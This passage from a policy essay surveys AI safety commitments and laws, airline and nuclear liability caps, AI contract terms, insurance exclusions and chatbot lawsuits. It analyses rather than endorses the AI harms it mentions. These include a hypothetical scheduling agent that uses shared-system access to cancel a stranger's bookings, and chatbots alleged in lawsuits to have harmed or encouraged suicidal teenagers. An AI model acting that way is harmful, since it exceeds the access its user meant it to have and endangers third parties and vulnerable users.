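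Three sets of rules now cover much of what the companies promised. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025, a year before the accord. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it meets binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The table compares their main terms for the largest developers.

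| Promise | Where it came first | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul, 2024 | Publish it and follow it | As in California | Write one, follow it and give it to the regulator |
| Assess dangers before release | White House, 2023 | Publish a summary with each new frontier model | As in California | Assess the risks and report to the regulator |
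| Use outside testers | White House, 2023 | Disclose how far the company used them | As in California | Usually required |
| Protect model weights | White House, 2023 | Describe the protection in the framework | As in California | Meet a stated security goal |
| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | Seoul, 2024 | No direct ban | No direct ban | Release only if the risks are acceptable |
| Report serious incidents to the government | In law; the earlier promises to share information were vague | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

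In the first five rows, the promise came one to two and a half years before the law. The timing alone doesn't prove that legislators copied the companies, but there are more direct signs that they did. Anthropic and others had published frameworks with risk thresholds, a distinctive idea, before any legislature required them. Both states also define a frontier model using the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's now-revoked order.

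The states mostly made the promise more binding and left its content to the companies. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own framework and then must follow it. If it doesn't, or if it misleads the public about the framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The developer can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

Europe went further by requiring outside testing in most cases and a judgment that the risks are acceptable. Its fines can also be much larger. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum of 3 per cent would be $1.5 billion, while a $1 million fine in California would be 0.002 per cent of revenue. The AI Act still applies to Meta, which refused to sign the code.

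The EU code influenced the accord's four layers. It already asked developers to divide responsibility for risk among managers, a monitoring function, internal or external assurance and a supervising board. Most of the accord's signatories had accepted those terms in Europe a year before they promised Trump a looser version.

Governors vetoed or weakened bills that would have required more than the companies had promised. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban. Companies had lobbied against both bills, so it is hard to say whether their earlier promises limited what became law or whether their political influence would have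 done so anyway.

### Which promises faded

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. The other five must therefore have averaged

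(16 × 17) ÷ 5 ≈ 54 per cent.

A company may protect its weights well and say little about it, so a zero means only that evidence is missing. Outsiders still cannot tell a company that keeps this promise quietly from one that ignores it. The study describes one moment, so it can't show whether companies became less careful over time.

The companies have retreated from some of their own safety commitments. In 2023 Google promised public reporting, but it published its first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. OpenAI's April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, though OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would announce the adjustment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to halt training of more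 powerful models whenever its safeguards were not ready. *Time*'s *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that the company would now delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave themselves these exceptions because a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals and may not make the world any safer. The Seoul commitments contained no exception for what competitors do, so both policies weaken the clearest promise in them. The policies are also realistic, because a company is unlikely to keep a burdensome promise for long when its rivals have not made it or might break it.

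### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that rival developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one.

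They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose that a passage has three words and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is

(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4,

so on average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. The measure is attractive because it is a single number that developers already track, and it falls fairly smoothly as models improve.

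Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Such training can make a model much better at programming while leaving its ability to predict ordinary text about the same, so a developer at the limit could keep making its models more powerful without appearing to.

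Whatever the measure, rivals would need to trust one another's numbers. The embedded evaluators could also help with this, and Amodei's September essay called them the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. Two problems would remain even with perfect measurement. No Chinese developer signed the accord, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products may break antitrust law unless the government approves it. Seeking approval would involve the government in an agreement that the companies were offering as an alternative to waiting for government action.

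### A first draft of law, or a substitute for it

The accord's text supports reading it as a first draft of legislation, since it says that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law. Legislators often know less than companies about what testing can achieve, and a period of voluntary practice shows them which terms work. For example, companies had already written a dozen safety frameworks by the time California required them, so it was hard to argue that the requirement could not be met.

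Critics can cite the same federal government's record. The 2023 commitments led to a binding order, but the next president revoked it. Its replacement substituted a voluntary window for a compulsory report, then cut the window from 90 days to 30. Trump opposes new federal legislation, and Congress is at an impasse. Johnson told reporters that the technology had moved so fast that the House task force's earlier legislative proposals were obsolete. Meanwhile, the accord gives politicians something to cite when voters ask what they have done. OpenAI's Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, which makes it harder to present the bargain as one between a regulator and the companies it regulates.

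The accord may not have displaced a federal law, though, because Congress had failed to agree on one before the companies signed. It is more likely to hurt the states, if Congress cites it as a reason to override them. On the evidence so far, voluntary safety terms become binding when a legislature that was not party to the original bargain writes them into law, as happened in California, New York and the European Union. The White House negotiated promises in 2023 and again in 2026 but has not yet turned either set into a lasting rule.

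### The four tests

The 2023 commitments have outlasted the administration that obtained them, and almost all of their wording reappeared in the Seoul text. It is too early to judge whether the June 2026 order and the September accord will last. A later president could withdraw the order as easily as Trump withdrew Biden's.

The promises bind only those who made them, but the laws based on them also apply to other developers. California requires large developers to publish a framework even if they never signed anything, and New York will do the same from January. Companies that buy or invest in AI can also use the frameworks to compare developers.

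The safety framework has done better on the third test than any other voluntary AI term. Two states and the EU adopted it within two years of the Seoul summit. Outside testing is binding only in Europe. No legislature has yet adopted embedded evaluators, and others can't easily copy the government's 30-day framework while it is secret.

A company can leave the accord and face only some bad publicity. California law lets a company rewrite its safety framework but not abandon it. Embedded evaluation could become harder for companies to drop if Anthropic and Accenture spend the $2 billion they expect to, because the money would fund a profession whose members need AI companies to keep letting them in.

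## Liability limits for early aviation and nuclear power

Testers and auditors try to prevent accidents, but they do not decide who pays if one happens. Airlines in the 1920s and reactor makers in the 1950s feared that a single accident could ruin them, and governments limited what they would have to pay. Airlines later raised their limit by contract, while Congress has repeatedly renewed the limit for nuclear power.

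### The Warsaw limit

The Warsaw Convention, a treaty of October 1929, set common rules for international flights. It limited what an airline owed for a passenger's death or injury to 125,000 gold francs, about $8,300. The law firm Benesch describes the treaty as a response to insurers' fear of unlimited damages. According to a 1985 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *In Re Korean Air Lines Disaster of Sept. 1, 1983*, the limit was also meant to help a young industry attract capital. In return for the limit, an airline had to pay passengers up to that amount unless it could prove that it had not been negligent, and the limit did not apply to wilful misconduct.

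The United States joined the Warsaw Convention in 1934. The Hague Protocol of 1955 doubled the convention's liability limit to about $16,600, according to ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), but the United States did not ratify the protocol. On 15 November 1965, the US government gave six months' notice that it would leave the convention because of the limit, according to FitzGerald's *Liability Rules in the International Carriage of Passengers by Air*. Airlines would then have faced unlimited claims in American courts.

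The State Department offered to withdraw the notice if a better international agreement looked likely. Governments met in Montreal in February 1966 but failed to reach one. Shortly before the deadline, members of the airlines' trade association made an "interim" deal of their own, the Montreal Agreement. On journeys to, from or through the United States, they accepted a limit of $75,000 per passenger and gave up the defence that they had not been negligent. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, approved the agreement on 13 May, and the government withdrew its notice two days before the deadline.

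### How a contract changed a treaty

The treaty itself made this possible, because Article 22(1) let an airline and a passenger agree on a higher limit by "special contract". In a federal appeals court opinion, Judge Oakes noted that the Montreal Agreement was by its own terms such a contract. It worked in three steps:

1. The airlines signed the agreement and filed it with the American regulator.
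2. Each airline put the new terms into its conditions of carriage and gave its passengers a printed notice of them.
3. A passenger who bought a ticket accepted those conditions, so every ticket became a special contract under Article 22(1).

The treaty's wording stayed the same, and no other government had to ratify anything. The higher limit depended on the ticket, not on the passenger's nationality or the aircraft. If a plane flying from Rome to New York by way of Paris had crashed on the first leg, the family of a passenger booked to New York could have claimed up to $75,000, while the family of someone booked only to Paris could normally have claimed no more than $16,600.

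The agreement was voluntary in form only. McGilchrist writes in *Notices in the Passenger Ticket* that the United States extracted it in return for staying in the treaty, and that airlines had to join to keep flying there. A later federal regulation, *14 C.F.R. Part 203*, provided that an airline could become a participant "by operation of law", without signing.

### An interim deal that lasted three decades

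Governments signed further protocols in 1971 and 1975, but none of them replaced the $75,000 limit for travel to the United States. The agreement did not adjust the figure for inflation. American consumer prices rose about 4.7-fold between 1966 and 1995, so by 1995 the limit was worth, in 1966 money,

$75,000 ÷ 4.7 ≈ $16,000.

This was slightly less than the Hague limit that the United States had declined to accept.

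Courts still enforced the limit. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines flight, killing all 269 people on board. Their families argued that the airline could not use the limit because it had printed the notice on its tickets in 8-point type, while the agreement required 10-point. The district court rejected the argument in 1985, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1989. The families escaped the limit only because a jury later found wilful misconduct by the airline.

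The airlines gave up the limit as they had accepted it, by private agreement. They did so in two agreements of 1995 and 1996, which the American Bar Association lists alongside the 1966 one. They could still argue that they had not been negligent, but only against the part of a claim above roughly $140,000. The Montreal Convention of 1999, which took effect in 2003, adopted much the same two-part rule and provides for a review of the threshold every five years to account for inflation. By the late 1990s, the 1966 terms had been the basic rule for American routes for about thirty years, and they remained the fallback until the new treaty replaced them.

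### Why companies would not run reactors

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. That year Francis McCune of General Electric, which wanted to sell reactors, warned a congressional committee that an accident could cost more than the assets of any contractor or insurer. Mazuzan and Walker, in *The Structure of Atomic Regulation*, describe the three years of bargaining that followed.

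Insurers normally base prices on past losses, but nuclear power had no loss record. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, let a group of insurance executives study its secret data. They concluded that a catastrophe was unlikely but could be worse than anything known in industry. Philip Sporn, who ran a large electricity company, pointed out that only working reactors could provide the missing experience, and that companies could not run them without insurance.

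The insurers formed three pools and offered about $60 million per plant, four times the most they had ever made available to another industry. At a closed meeting in March 1956, the electricity companies said this was not enough. Consolidated Edison had said a year earlier that the lack of insurance would not delay its reactor. It now said it would build the reactor but not put fuel in it. Other companies said they would not start construction.

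Some people doubted that the problem was urgent. An expert panel reported in January 1956 that a lack of insurance could not hold up private projects for at least two or three years, and it regarded federal insurance as a last resort. Representative Chet Holifield complained that companies which had campaigned for private nuclear power had become "a little coy" about paying for it. The companies may have exaggerated the problem, since they stood to gain from a federal promise. But insurers did limit how much coverage they would provide, and Congress acted before anyone knew whether companies would build with only that much.

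### Sixty million plus five hundred million

The Price-Anderson Act, named after Representative Melvin Price and Senator Clinton Anderson, became law on 2 September 1957. It required the operator of a large reactor to buy all the private insurance available. The government then added an indemnity, a promise to cover losses above that amount, of up to $500 million. Finally, the Act capped everyone's liability for one accident at the sum of the two:

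$60 million + $500 million = $560 million.

If an accident had caused $300 million in damage, the insurers would have paid $60 million and the government $240 million. If the damage had been $900 million, victims would have received $560 million and had to ask Congress for the other $340 million. In either case, the operator would have paid nothing beyond its premiums and a small federal fee. The same protection covered companies that designed the plant or supplied its parts.

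James Ramey, the congressional committee's staff director, suggested the $500 million ceiling because it was halfway between zero and a billion, so the figure had little to do with the likely damage. Anderson, a former insurance executive, thought Congress would not agree to an unlimited commitment. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted no ceiling, because any figure would be arbitrary and might leave victims without full compensation. One of its commissioners weakened this argument by testifying that the worst accident at a fairly small reactor would cause at most $200 million of property damage. The commission then sent revised estimates of up to $900 million for a reactor about the size of one already planned near Chicago, but the committee kept the $500 million ceiling.

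Price-Anderson is a statute, but the industry negotiated much of its content. The insurers set the size of the first layer of cover by deciding how much they would sell. The electricity companies obtained the second layer by refusing to go ahead without it. The government's budget office proposed that the insurers sell the extra cover and the government reinsure them, but the committee dropped the plan after the insurers objected. Like the music royalty of 1909, the Act turned a bargain among interested parties into law while the technology was young.

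### A ten-year measure that runs to 2065

Congress intended the Price-Anderson Act to last ten years. It was never designed as a permanent subsidy, according to *Risk, Subsidies, and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) on the law professors' blog Legal Planet. Besides short extensions in 1964 and 2003, Congress has renewed the Act five times. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report drafted for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists the changes to the law up to 2005.

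| Renewed in | Until | Main change for large reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1977 | The federal share falls as private insurance grows |
| 1975 | 1987 | After a large accident, every operator owes up to $5 million per reactor |
| 1988 | 2002 | That sum rises to $63 million |
| 2005 | 2025 | It rises to $95.8 million, with regular adjustments for inflation |
| 2024 | 2065 | The terms stay much the same for 40 more years |

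An expiry date affects only new reactors, because existing ones keep their cover for as long as they operate.

The 1975 change gradually removed the federal indemnity. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the operators' shared obligation and the private insurance then available came to

80 × $5 million + $160 million = $560 million.

The industry could now cover the whole of the original limit, and the limit has risen since. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and operators owe up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) calculates the pool as

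95 × $158 million + $500 million ≈ $15.5 billion,

or $16.3 billion with a 5 per cent surcharge that operators may also have to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) still counted 94 licensed reactors in August 2026. The 95th is a closed reactor in California that remains in the pool, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

No American accident has come near the limit. The largest payout, about $71 million, followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and private insurance covered all of it. But Arceneaux and colleagues found estimates of $6 billion to $57 billion for the most severe accidents at American plants, and an accident at the top of that range would leave about $40 billion unpaid. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan cost more than $200 billion. Congress has promised to consider further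 help if damages exceed the limit but has not said where the money would come from. Victims might also have to wait, because an operator pays at most $24.7 million a year per reactor and would take more than six years to pay the full $158 million.

### How large the subsidy is

In 1992 Benjamin Zycher argued that the cap was not an actual subsidy, because no accident had ever exceeded it. The economist Anthony Heyes replied in the magazine Regulation (2002) that if the government paid for his car insurance, it would be helping him whether or not he crashed. Heyes is right, since the cap spares operators the cost of insuring against the largest accidents, but it is much harder to say how much they save.

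Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the subsidy was worth up to $33 million a year per reactor, in 2001 dollars. They extrapolated from the premiums operators paid for their existing cover to the cover operators would need without a cap. In 1998 Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected that study's misreading of the insurance rules, which cut the estimate to about a tenth. Grist reports an official estimate of about $30 million per reactor in 1991 dollars, close to Dubin and Rothwell's figure.

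Heyes later warned readers not to trust either academic estimate, including his own. The method assumes that insurers know the true odds of a catastrophe and price them correctly, but nobody knows those odds.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* used government studies of accident risks instead and estimated only about $600,000 a year per reactor, less than 1 per cent of the cost of power from a new plant. The office cautioned that the estimate was not precise.

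A simple calculation shows why the results differ so much. An accident that cost $100 billion would exceed today's pool by about $84 billion. If the chance of one at a given reactor is one in a million each year, the average annual cost above the cap is

$84 billion ÷ 1,000,000 = $84,000.

If the chance is one in ten thousand, it is $8.4 million. Very few reactors have had a severe accident, so we cannot tell from the record which estimate of the chance is closer to the truth.

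The low estimates are consistent with the industry's insistence that it could not build without the cap. A company deciding whether to build has to consider the one accident that would bankrupt it, and no insurer sells cover for hundreds of billions of dollars. The cap can therefore cost the public little in an average year and still determine whether anyone builds a reactor. This explains why the industry wants the cap, but not why the public should carry the risk. Heyes accepts that the protection made sense for an infant industry and thinks its defenders now need a better reason.

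### Whether the cap made reactors less safe

A company that will not pay for the worst damage has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard. Heyes thinks the logic is sound but found little or no hard evidence of its effect on nuclear plants. All large American reactors have the same liability limit, so nobody can compare them with similar plants that lack it.

Operators still have a lot to lose from an accident. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what insurers paid on the public's claims. The liability cap does not apply to damage to the operator's own plant. Since 1975 each operator has also had a financial interest in safety at other companies' plants. These incentives are weaker for an accident like Fukushima, where most of the damage could fall on the public.

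Congress relied mainly on licensing and inspection to make up the difference. In 1955, the insurers had called strict safety standards and an expert review committee essential conditions for cover. The 1957 law made the committee permanent and required it to publish its reports on proposed reactors.

The early regulator was not a strong counterweight, however. According to Mazuzan and Walker, its general manager said in 1955 that the idea was "to get into the licensee's business as little as possible". Regulation also leaves companies some choice over safety. In a Canadian court case in the 1990s over a similar cap, an expert witness testified that the electricity company Ontario Hydro had discretion over safety measures and looked for cheaper alternatives. The US Department of Energy (2023) argues that indemnifying the contractors who run its nuclear sites supports safe practice, but it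 is defending its own programme.

The evidence doesn't show that the liability cap made American reactors less safe. But it suggests that a cap is riskier without a regulator who can refuse a licence, because lawsuits are then not enough on their own to deter carelessness.

### The four tests

The Montreal Agreement meets the first three tests. It was an interim deal, but it outlasted the Civil Aeronautics Board, which closed in 1985. It bound airlines that had not signed it and set the terms for millions of passengers who had never heard of it. American regulations adopted it, and CustomsMobile shows that they still included the $75,000 rule in May 2025, long after newer agreements had made it largely irrelevant. The 1999 treaty kept its principle that an airline should pay smaller claims without arguing about fault.

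On the fourth test, a single airline could not easily leave the agreement, because leaving meant giving up flights to the United States. The airlines could easily have improved it together, because the treaty let them promise passengers more at any time. They took almost thirty years to do so, as the low limit suited them and passengers had no say.

Price-Anderson passes all four tests. It has outlived both men it is named after and is due to last more than a century. It also affects people who have nothing to do with nuclear power, because ordinary American property insurance excludes nuclear accidents and leaves homeowners to rely on the Act. International treaties on nuclear liability drew on it, and some writers now propose a version for AI.

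The Act would be difficult to repeal even though the industry is no longer young. Operators and their suppliers say they would not join new projects without a liability limit. Since 2008 the United States has also belonged to a treaty that requires each member to have this kind of compensation system, so letting the Act lapse without a substitute would conflict with the treaty. The 2021 report to the NRC recommended extending the Act by only ten years, so that Congress could reconsider the terms as reactor designs changed, but Congress extended it by forty.

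## Who pays when AI causes harm

Congress decided who would pay for a nuclear accident while private companies were still reluctant to run reactors. AI is already in wide use without a comparable law. Instead, developers' contracts, insurance policies and confidential settlements mostly determine who pays.

### What customers agree to

A company that builds a product on a frontier model normally accepts the developer's standard terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, offer the company's models "as is" and leave the customer to judge whether an output suits the task. Neither side is liable to the other for more than the fees the customer paid "in the previous 12 months", even for negligence, and neither is liable for indirect losses such as lost profits. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers sets almost the same cap but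 lifts it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

Both contracts send disputes to private arbitration, so judges get few chances to rule on these terms. An arbitrator's decision ends the dispute but sets no precedent.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) now include a clause for AI agents, which can send messages and spend money without a person approving each step. Under the clause, users decide what access their agents have and are "responsible for actions they take". The clause appeared on 30 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

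Developers do accept one large risk. If a copyright owner sues a paying business customer over a model's output, the developer promises to defend the case and pay the damages, and the usual cap does not apply. Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM, Google and Anthropic had all made such promises by the end of 2023, though generally not to users of free versions, according to Mondaq. The promises have exceptions, such as when an OpenAI customer ignored its filters, altered the output or should have known it was likely to infringe.

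The developer should carry this risk because it chose the training data, which the customer cannot inspect. Customers should arguably carry other risks, because only they know what they will use the model for. The same model might sort one customer's email and manage another's warehouse, and a developer with unlimited liability would have to charge both customers for the danger of the warehouse use. But the developer usually knows more about how its model fails, and the cap on its liability gives it little financial reason to share that knowledge.

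### When an agent harms a stranger

Suppose a small haulage company builds a scheduling agent on a developer's model and pays the developer $2,000 a month. The agent can change bookings in a system that many companies share. While tidying up the haulage company's bookings, it cancels a wholesaler's cold storage, and $900,000 of food spoils. The wholesaler has no contract with the haulage company or the developer.

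1. The wholesaler sues the haulage company. It has to prove carelessness, for example that the company gave the agent more access than it needed. Suppose that it wins the full amount.
2. The haulage company asks the developer to contribute. The copyright indemnity does not cover spoiled food, and the cap limits the claim to 12 × $2,000 = $24,000. The developer may owe nothing if an arbitrator treats the damages as an indirect loss.
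3. The haulage company turns to its insurer. An ordinary liability policy might well pay, but if the policy excludes AI, the company must find at least $900,000 − $24,000 = $876,000 itself.
4. If the company has only $200,000, it goes bankrupt. The wholesaler receives at most $224,000 and loses the other $676,000, unless its own insurance covers the food.

The wholesaler never agreed to the cap, so it can also sue the developer for the full loss. It would have to persuade a court that the developer was negligent or that the model was a defective product. Even then, the developer might be able to recover the money from its customer. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires customers to cover outsiders' claims related to applications they have built. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to their inputs, which might include the instructions they gave an agent. But a bankrupt customer cannot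 cover a claim, so a suit by the wholesaler is the one route by which the developer might pay most of the loss.

### How insurers are excluding AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that lawyers who specialise in insurance cover call this "silent AI". Insurers had a similar problem with hacking twenty years ago. Their main worry about AI is that it can repeat one error many times. In Lyons's example, a badly adjusted AI inspection system approves an entire run of defective parts, which leads to thousands of claims.

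In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. Insurance Journal (2026) describes a wider exclusion by the insurer Berkley, for policies that protect directors and professional advisers. It applies to almost any use or development of AI, including a failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI.

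Courts have yet to interpret the new wording. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the standard forms define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". An insurer could argue that an inspection system's pass-or-fail result for a part is a "response". The policy may also not settle how much of a role AI must play in an injury for the exclusion to apply. Suppose a chatbot drafts the instructions for a ladder and misstates the maximum load, an employee approves them, and a buyer falls. The injury arose partly from the chatbot's error and partly from the employee's.

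Insurers have moved quickly to get permission to use AI exclusions. More than 60 filed for them in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of large insurers' requests by April, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. But in July, Insurance Journal found that nobody yet knew how many insurers had added the exclusions to their policies. A lawyer it interviewed expected rapid adoption, but thought that some insurers would hold back to keep customers or would charge extra for AI instead. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally said that many companies had already lost cover, but Kenneally's firm sells evidence about AI risks to insurers and so benefits from alarm about them.

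Insurers defend exclusions as a way to keep insuring a company's other risks. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms, said that without exclusions an insurer might refuse the customer altogether. CSIS replies that many businesses treat activities they can't insure as off limits.

### Insurance as a regulator

A small market for AI insurance is growing to fill the gap. Armilla AI (2026) offers a separate policy with a limit of up to $25 million. With the insurer Chaucer, it also sells cover for losses from "AI agent actions" where there was no cyberattack, according to Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI*, which would suit the haulage company. The start-up Harbor plans to monitor its customers' agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

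Some of these insurers also set safety standards. Fortune (2025) reports that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers a standard for AI agents, independent audits that try to make the agents leak data or act dangerously, and insurance priced according to how safe the system is.

Insurers have regulated other technologies this way. Fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and local governments still adopt its codes as law. If AI insurance follows that path, an insurer's checklist could become the general standard of reasonable care. CSIS acknowledges the objection that insurers are unelected and need only consider their own losses, but answers that legislation is often impossible to pass or out of date by the time it passes.

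Insurance can also create moral hazard, which is critics' objection to the nuclear cap. LawAI, a research group, lists the tools insurers use against this: safety conditions, audits, lower premiums for safer customers and refusal to pay after reckless conduct. These tools work only if the insurer can see what the customer is doing, and CSIS thinks the difficulty of seeing this is the main obstacle in AI. An insurer often doesn't know which models a company uses, or for what.

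The new policies are much too small for the developers themselves. CSIS puts their limits at $25 million to $50 million. OpenAI is reportedly insured for about $300 million, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement with authors. In October 2026 Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

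### What the Character.AI settlement left undecided

The wholesaler's claim against the developer would depend partly on whether an AI system counts as a product. The best-known American case on that question ended before an appeals court could consider it.

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024, aged 14, after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She also sued Google, which had recently rehired Character.AI's two founders and licensed some of its technology in a $2.7 billion deal.

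The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss the case on that ground, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, interprets this wording as a sign of her discomfort with the question. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, the Free Speech Center reports.

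Conway also held that the app was a product, but only for claims about defects in its design and not about "ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. That probably covers a claim that the app failed to check users' ages, but not a claim that a character said something cruel. Much of the harm in such cases comes from a mixture of design and expression, as when the app's design keeps a distressed user talking. She let the product liability claims against Google and the founders go ahead too, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Futurism.

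These were early rulings. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's account is true, so Garcia did not yet have to prove that the app caused her son's death. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that the defendants had no automatic right to appeal the speech question immediately.

On 7 January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this case and others brought by families in Colorado, Texas and New York. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that they did not disclose the terms or admit liability. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

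Other families can cite Conway's order, but it does not bind other judges. Nobody knows whether an appeals court would have treated the chatbot's words as speech, where it would have drawn the line between design and expression, or whether Google would have shared the liability. The litigation may still have changed the product. In October 2025, before settling, Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats.

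Settling spared the families a trial and years of appeals, and they had no duty to make law for anyone else. But a company that expects many similar suits has a reason to settle the most sympathetic ones. Suppose that 50 later claimants want $10 million each. If the first appeal goes against the company, each has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and otherwise 10 per cent. The company thinks it would lose that first appeal 70 per cent of the time if the facts were bad for it, but only 30 per cent of the time with a weaker case. The average later claimant's chance of winning is then

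0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45% if the strong case goes first,

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25% if the weak case goes first.

The difference is worth 0.20 × 50 × $10 million = $100 million to the company, so it should be willing to pay far more than the strong claim is worth to keep that claim from reaching the appeals court. No public evidence shows that Character.AI or Google reasoned like this. But the incentive exists, so the order in which companies settle cases can shape the law.

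### The suits still open

Lawsuits against OpenAI could now provide the court test that Character.AI avoided by settling. OpenAI was facing similar suits when those cases settled, including one by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who they say used ChatGPT as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that its product was responsible for his death. Any of these families may settle too.

A group of state attorneys general began investigating OpenAI in June 2026, according to CSIS, and several states have sued it over harm from its chatbot. California's separate suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law. Neither kind of claim depends on what OpenAI's customers agreed to, so its terms of service offer little protection against them.

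States settle too, but their terms tend to be more public. Delaware and California published the conditions they set for OpenAI's restructuring, while the terms the Character.AI families agreed to are secret. When those families settled, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, was investigating how chatbots affect children and teenagers. Such an investigation can end in a published order that binds one company and serves as a warning to others, but it does not compensate families the way a successful lawsuit would.

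### Whether ordinary law is enough

Some opponents of special AI liability rules think existing rules work. Under negligence law, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the seller of a defective product pays for the harm however careful it was. Both give companies a reason to prevent accidents without requiring legislators to predict them.

For example, suppose that an accident would cost $500 million, and that $2 million of extra testing would cut its probability from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The testing prevents an average loss of

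0.008 × $500 million = $4 million.

A developer facing strict liability would save $4 million by spending $2 million on testing. Under negligence law, skipping testing that saves more than it costs would count as careless, so the developer would again do better to test.

The argument fails if the developer can't pay for all the harm. If it has only $100 million, the testing reduces its expected payments by 0.008 × $100 million = $0.8 million under strict liability. Under negligence law it could save at most 0.01 × $100 million = $1 million. Both savings are less than the $2 million the testing costs, so the developer has no financial reason to test, though the public would still gain $4 million. The largest developers have far more money than this, but they may also be able to cause far larger accidents.

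Ordinary law has practical weaknesses too. The company usually holds the evidence of its own carelessness, and if the strongest cases settle, courts have fewer chances to explain what care requires. Even so, a new rule that reduces liability should give the public something better in return.

### A safe harbour for certified developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to set safety standards and check developers against them. A developer could choose to join, and in return nobody could bring a tort claim (a civil claim for harm) against it over its customers' misuse of its models.

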